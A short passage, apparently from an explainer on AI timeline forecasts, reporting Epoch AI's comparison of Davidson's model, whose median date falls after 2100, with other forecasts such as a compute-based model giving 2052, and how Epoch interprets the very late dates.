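Epoch AI compared this model with nine other forecasts in a review whose figures date from 2022. Davidson's model gave a median date after 2100, while a model that projected when computing power would reach levels estimated from the brain and evolution gave 2052. Epoch AI interprets the very late dates in models like Davidson's as mostly representing futures in which general AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. On that reading, his 8% averages over futures in which premise 1 is true and futures in which it is false.
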